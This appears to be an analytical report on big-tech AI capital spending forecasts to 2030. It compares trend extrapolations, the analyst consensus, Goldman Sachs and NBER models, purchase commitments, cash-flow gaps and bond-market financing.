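If Epoch AI's trend continues, the big five would spend $1.32 trillion on capital expenditure in 2027. Forecasts are closer to the trend than they were a year earlier, when analysts expected less than 70% of what the trend later projected for 2026.

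### A consensus that goes flat

Analysts expect capital spending to almost stop growing after 2027. In the consensus forecast that Vanguard compiled, spending reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stays at or below $1.2 trillion through 2030. Growth would fall from roughly 40% in 2027 to less than 10% in 2028, and spending would dip slightly in 2029.

S&P Global's figure of $5.3 trillion in further spending by the big five by 2030 almost certainly reflects the same consensus as Vanguard's figures, which add up to $5.4 trillion for 2026 to 2030. S&P Global also says that the five companies spent $1.1 trillion over the past five years, which matches Vanguard's total for 2021 to 2025. American Century's *From the Cloud to Chips* (2026), which adds two neoclouds to the big five, also shows growth peaking in 2026 and then dropping sharply. It used FactSet's data, so it isn't independent evidence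 of a slowdown either.

If the companies' spending stayed constant from 2027, the number of servers in use would still grow for several years, because servers bought in 2027 with six-year lives stay in use until 2033. FactSet (2026) points out that a growing share of capex will go on replacing worn-out equipment, which makes total spending harder to cut.

Still, no company has said that it expects its spending to stop growing in 2028. The estimates are probably flat mainly because of how analysts forecast years for which companies have given no guidance. If analysts raise the 2030 estimate by 33%, the average revision of the past decade, it will reach $1.6 trillion. A 183% increase, like the one for fiscal 2027, would take it to $3.4 trillion.

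### Goldman Sachs's $7.6 trillion model

*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) estimates AI infrastructure spending by everyone, not just the big five, at $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, rising from $765 billion to $1.6 trillion a year. Lee and Greenbaum work at the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, which is separate from the bank's research department, and they call their model a scenario framework, not a forecast.

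The model starts from what analysts expect Nvidia's data center business to earn and assumes that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on computing hardware. The other inputs give the cost of putting one chip to work:

- The chip and its share of the server cost $80,500.
- The chip draws 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 with cooling and other overhead.
- Data centers cost $15 million per megawatt, so 3.6 kilowatts cost $54,000. In 2026, 15% of the space already exists, which lowers the average to $45,900.
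- New power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt, or $9,000.

The total is $135,400 per chip, if the $15 million applies to all the power a site draws. The whole model then fits in one line:

total spending = (Nvidia revenue ÷ 0.75) × ($135,400 ÷ $80,500)

Working backward from $765 billion gives Nvidia revenue of about $341 billion in 2026.

Lee and Greenbaum vary the cost of a data center from $11 million to $19 million per megawatt. Each $4 million difference changes the cost per chip by $12,240, or 9%, and total spending in 2026 by about $70 billion. Over the six years, it would raise or lower the $7.6 trillion total by roughly $650 billion. This is slightly less than 9% because the model assumes that more of the space will already exist in later years.

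Nvidia's share has a larger effect. If Nvidia received 60% of hardware spending and its revenue stayed the same, the 2026 total would be $956 billion. Lee and Greenbaum count the mix of chips among their four most important assumptions, but in their baseline a shift to cheaper chips from other suppliers mostly changes who earns the profit, because buyers use the savings to buy more computing. That is plausible while computing is scarce. But Nvidia's share of hyperscaler spending has been falling, so a total that assumes it stays at 75% may well be too low.

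They consider the useful life of chips the most influential assumption. A company that wants to keep $2 trillion worth of chips running has to replace $500 billion of them each year if they last four years, but only $333 billion if they last six.

They found that 25% more or less memory per chip would change the total only modestly, which now looks doubtful. TrendForce has since estimated that memory and storage make up 47% of the nine largest cloud companies' capex. At that share, 25% more memory would add about 12%, or $900 billion, to a $7.6 trillion total.

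### The trend carried to 2030

Epoch AI's fitted trend of 72% a year has been more accurate so far than the consensus, so the second column below extends it from Epoch's $770 billion for 2026. The third assumes that the US economy grows by 5% a year in nominal dollars from about $32.5 trillion. The fourth uses the more modest assumption that spending keeps rising by $361 billion a year, the increase that Vanguard's figures show for 2026.

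| Year | 72% growth each year | Share of US GDP | $361 billion more each year | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.77 trillion | 2.4% | $0.78 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.32 trillion | 3.9% | $1.14 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.28 trillion | 6.4% | $1.50 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $3.92 trillion | 10% | $1.86 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $6.74 trillion | 17% | $2.22 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

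Private investment of every kind in the United States, from houses to software, will be about $5.5 trillion in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. If it grows with the economy, it will be about $6.7 trillion in 2030, as much as the trend implies five companies would invest that year. The comparison is loose because the companies also build abroad, but the trend would require investment far beyond anything in the historical record, including Britain's railways at about 7% of national income.

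Spending that grows faster than the economy takes up a rising share of it. The time until it reaches a given share is:

years = log(limit ÷ current share) ÷ log((1 + spending growth) ÷ (1 + economic growth))

If the big five's capex kept growing 72% a year and US GDP 5%, capex would pass 10% of GDP in about three years and 100% in less than eight. The companies would run out of buyers, workers, electricity or lenders long before that. The growth rate therefore has to fall, but this calculation doesn't show when.

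Spending can keep rising while its growth rate falls. In the fourth column, growth slows from 46% in 2027 to 19% in 2030, yet spending almost triples in four years. That column nearly matches the consensus for 2027, but the consensus then assumes that spending stops rising, which is a much stronger claim than slower percentage growth. Dell'Oro's forecast of over $3 trillion for all data centers in 2030, about half from the big four, falls between the two extremes.

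Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the industry to spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", as Wachter and Wachter quote him. Starting from Goldman Sachs' estimate of $1 trillion for worldwide AI investment in 2026, reaching $2 trillion in 2028 would require growth of 41% a year, and reaching $3 trillion in 2029 would require 44%. Amodei's forecast therefore implies considerably slower growth than a continuation of the trend. Anthropic's cautious planning does not depend on this forecast.

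### Signed commitments

Purchase commitments are the best evidence that spending will stay high for the next year or two. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) points out that the buyer does not record a debt until the supplier delivers. Until then, these sums are missing from both capex and the balance sheet.

Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $811 billion at the end of June to $924 billion at the end of September. Citing a Bloomberg count, 赵 reported that Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion including leases that have not started and other obligations, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data center leases that have not begun. For the big five together, Bloomberg counted $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases.

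The companies do not publish how much of these totals will become capex each year. If the $1.9 trillion fell due evenly over three years, it would cover 58% of the 2027 consensus, or 35% if spread over five. Those shares are too high because the total includes energy, Meta's consumer devices, the films and other content that Alphabet and Amazon license, and some leases that will never count as capex. The total is also slightly out of date, since Microsoft's purchase figure is from June.

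Commitments can also understate what a company might owe. Meta has agreed to rent its Hyperion data center in Louisiana for four years from 2029, with options to extend to 20 years. Its initial lease commitment is about $12.3 billion. But Meta has also promised to cover the losses of the project's bondholders if it leaves before the 20 years are up, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that 赵 reported. Meta thinks it is unlikely to have to pay, so it records no liability.

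This makes a sudden drop in spending in 2027 less likely, but it gives much less support to the forecasts for 2029 and 2030. If demand falls short, the companies will have to keep paying for capacity they no longer want, as Britain's railway investors did in 1847.

### Cash flow against capex

From the spring of 2023 to the spring of 2026, the big five's cash from operations grew by about 23% a year and their cash capex by about 70%. Epoch AI extended both lines and found that they would cross around the third quarter of 2026, when free cash flow for the group would reach zero. The date depends on the ratio of the two and on how fast it shrinks:

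years until crossing = log(cash flow ÷ capex) ÷ log(1.70 ÷ 1.23)

In 2025 the big four's capex equaled 72% of their operating cash flow. The formula then gives almost exactly one year, or about the middle of 2026. Epoch's estimate ranges from the second to the fourth quarter depending on where the fit begins, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter.

Capex overtook operating cash flow when projected or slightly earlier. Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that the five companies' combined capex had already begun to exceed their operating cash flow in the second quarter. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, according to Fitzgerald. Epoch's trends had implied that this would happen in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion was partly due to a European fine and to inventory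 for the AI chips it sells, so its free cash flow may recover for a time.

The big four together generated $62 billion of free cash flow in the 12 months to September, down from $151 billion in the 12 months to June. Another fall of that size would make the yearly figure negative. The companies remain very profitable because they have not yet deducted most of the cost of the new equipment from their profits as depreciation.

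The table compares each spending path with the big four's operating cash flow, assuming the cash flow keeps growing 23% a year from $580 billion in 2025. It leaves out Oracle's much smaller cash flow and treats all capex as cash, so the gaps between spending and cash flow are somewhat too large.

| Year | Operating cash flow | Gap at consensus capex | Gap if capex grows 72% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
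| 2026 | $713 billion | $64 billion | $57 billion |
| 2027 | $877 billion | $223 billion | $447 billion |
| 2028 | $1.08 trillion | $121 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.33 trillion | None | $2.6 trillion |
| 2030 | $1.63 trillion | None | $5.1 trillion |

If spending matches the consensus, the companies will need outside money for about three years and then have surplus cash. S&P Global Ratings also does not expect free cash flow to recover until 2029. It generally assumes in its models that revenue growth picks up and capex growth slows from 2028. The recovery therefore depends on a slowdown in capex growth, which analysts have repeatedly predicted too early. If capex keeps exceeding the consensus, the recovery will come later.

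Arete Research, a London firm, expected capex to take nearly all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and projected a $600 billion gap (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). Oracle, the first of the five to run out of free cash flow, told investors in October that its free cash flow would be positive again by 2028, 赵 reported. It plans to have suppliers and customers pay more of the early cost.

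### Borrowing the difference

The companies have already begun borrowing heavily. New debt equaled 9% of the big five's capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026, according to FactSet. Their total debt is now about $700 billion. In June, Alphabet also sold new shares for the first time in many years. The offering totaled $84.75 billion, but $40 billion of that mainly covers taxes on employees' stock.

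The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which implies total issuance of roughly $3.8 trillion a year. Other counts differ, with Fi-Desk giving $70 billion for US hyperscalers in all of 2025 and $115 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

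The 2027 gap in the table is 6% of the bond market at consensus capex, which is less than hyperscalers are already borrowing. On the 72% trend it is 12%, which would be difficult but perhaps possible. Goldman's high case for 2027 is similar, with $1.4 trillion of capex requiring about $520 billion of outside money, or 14% of a year's issuance. If the 72% trend continued, the gap would be almost a third of the market in 2028 and larger than the entire market in 2030. Financing therefore looks unlikely to stop growth in 2027, but it would make another two or three years of 72% growth nearly impossible unless cash flow grew much faster.

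Four of the five companies have plenty of room to borrow, since their debt is at most about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Higher interest rates would not hurt them much either. A rise of one percentage point on all $700 billion of debt would cost $7 billion a year, about 1% of operating cash flow.

Oracle is in a much weaker position. In July, S&P cut its credit rating to one step above speculative grade, and many funds may not buy speculative-grade bonds. S&P had expected capex of $60 billion in Oracle's current fiscal year, then learned that Oracle planned $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P said it had "underestimated the scale of the investments" and now expects Oracle to fall almost $42 billion short of covering its spending that year, according to PPC Land. Rating analysts thus made the same mistake as stock analysts, and in this case it directly affected borrowing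 costs.

In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. It put hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The Bank was warning about how much damage a fall in spending could do, without forecasting one, and it also found that AI investment was supporting world growth.

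"Circular" is the most important of the three words for capex. OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from hyperscalers partly with money from investors, some of whom are also their suppliers. If investors stopped investing, the laboratories would struggle to pay their rent, and the hyperscalers would lose that income and the reason to build more.

The autumn fall in technology shares could affect capex mainly through Anthropic and OpenAI, because they, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, cannot build without selling shares. FactSet expected Anthropic to go public in 2026 and OpenAI in 2027. According to 赵, the Bank of England judged that even after the sharp fall, share prices were still high on some measures and depended heavily on AI delivering the expected profits.

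### The revenue needed to break even

Goldman Sachs estimates that hyperscalers will need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even on their spending, according to 新浪财经. The big five will have spent about $2.8 trillion from 2023 to 2027 if Goldman's forecast is right. If 60% goes on servers that last six years and the rest on buildings that last 25, these assets will lose about $325 billion of value a year. The AI share, three-quarters of that, is about $245 billion. By this rough calculation, $300 billion would cover a year's depreciation on the AI share of what they buy through 2027 and leave about $55 billion for electricity and staff.

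The $300 billion target rises if companies keep building. Each further year of spending at $1.2 trillion adds about $140 billion to yearly depreciation until the oldest servers retire, so a company could reach $300 billion in 2028 and still lose money in 2030. The same problem arose in David Cahn's revenue calculation.

Evidence on revenue was mixed in mid-2026. On first-quarter earnings calls, 54% of companies talked about AI and productivity, but only 2% quantified AI's effect on their earnings, according to the Goldman note that 龙 described. OpenAI and Anthropic were also cutting token prices to compete with each other. Lower prices could increase use enough to raise revenue, but if they do not, the laboratories will find it harder to meet their commitments.

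### What the spending implies about companies' expectations

Investment can also be evidence of what managers believe. In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Wachter and Wachter, one a finance professor at the Wharton School and the other at the investment firm Point72, estimate that AI equipment would have to become about 2.7 times more productive to justify the big five's plans.

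The argument uses the standard economic idea that a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar it invests only just covers its cost. If the technology becomes M times as productive, M times as much equipment is worth owning. An observer can then work out M from how much companies buy.

The big five spent $155 billion in 2022. The paper assumes that this only replaced equipment that had worn out, and that equipment lasts four years, so they owned $620 billion of it. Spending from 2024 to 2027, including the estimate for 2027, comes to $2,452 billion. That has to replace the old equipment's wear for one year, raise the stock to its new level, and then replace the larger stock's wear for three more years:

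2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + M − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × M)

Solving for M gives 2.69.

The result is moderately sensitive to the assumptions. If equipment lasts six years, M falls to 2.3. If much of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI, M is higher. The paper doesn't adjust for component prices, so when Amazon pays $20 billion more for memory, the method counts it as $20 billion of extra equipment, which makes M somewhat too high. If each company is treated as if it expected to be the only survivor, M ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

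Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, not because they had evidence for it. The scenarios imply very different levels of spending once companies only need to replace what wears out.

| Further jumps | Probability | Yearly spending from 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $441 billion |
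| One | 50% | $1.19 trillion |
| Two | 25% | $3.19 trillion |

The middle case is almost the same as the analysts' consensus for 2030, probably by coincidence. In the first case, AI stops improving after the gains that companies have already counted on, and their best response is to cut spending to little more than half its 2026 level, even though the earlier investment was justified. In this model, spending stays at $1 trillion or more only if AI's productivity makes another large jump. The added growth in US output by 2030 ranges from 5 percentage points with no further jumps to 58 with two.

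Wachter and Wachter say their method shows what managers must believe, not whether they are right. Managers may share a mistaken optimism, as they did about fiber-optic networks in the 1990s. Or each may be building to win a race that only some can win, in which case total investment exceeds what any consistent forecast would support. Wachter and Wachter also note that cautious managers may be investing too little. Because the method takes the 2027 estimate as an input, it cannot show whether that estimate is correct.

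### Signs that growth is bending

The first numerical guidance for 2027 should come with companies' results in January and February. A cut or a low first figure would matter most if the company blamed weak demand. When Microsoft lowered its 2026 figure in October, it cited late deliveries instead.

Companies may prefer to blame their suppliers, but limited supply and weak demand have different effects. If supply is the problem, chip rental prices stay high, order backlogs keep growing and companies postpone orders without canceling them. If demand is the problem, rental prices fall, backlogs stop growing and purchase commitments level off or shrink. By the end of September 2026, Alphabet's purchase commitments were still growing by 14% a quarter.

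Some signs are harder to interpret. In July Meta was reportedly planning to sell spare computing power to other companies. FactSet took this to mean that Meta could not yet use everything it was building, but also that outside demand was strong. Demand for Amazon's bonds was slightly weaker in the summer, when investors ordered 2.5 times the amount on offer, compared with 3.2 times in March. One bond sale is weak evidence, but a series of weaker sales would show lenders becoming more cautious before capex changed.

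Growth could also slow without any company cutting its plans. October guidance implies that the big five will spend about $235 billion in the last quarter of 2026. If they held that pace through 2027, they would spend about $940 billion that year.

| Growth each quarter in 2027 | Total for the year |
|---|---|
| None | $940 billion |
| About 6% | $1.1 trillion, the consensus |
| About 10% | $1.2 trillion, Goldman Sachs' forecast |
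| About 14% | $1.3 trillion, Epoch AI's trend |

Single quarters are noisy, but two consecutive quarters of growth well below 6% would put the year on course to miss the consensus forecast for the first time since 2023. If server shipments kept rising at the same time, the slowdown would more likely reflect cheaper memory than weaker demand.
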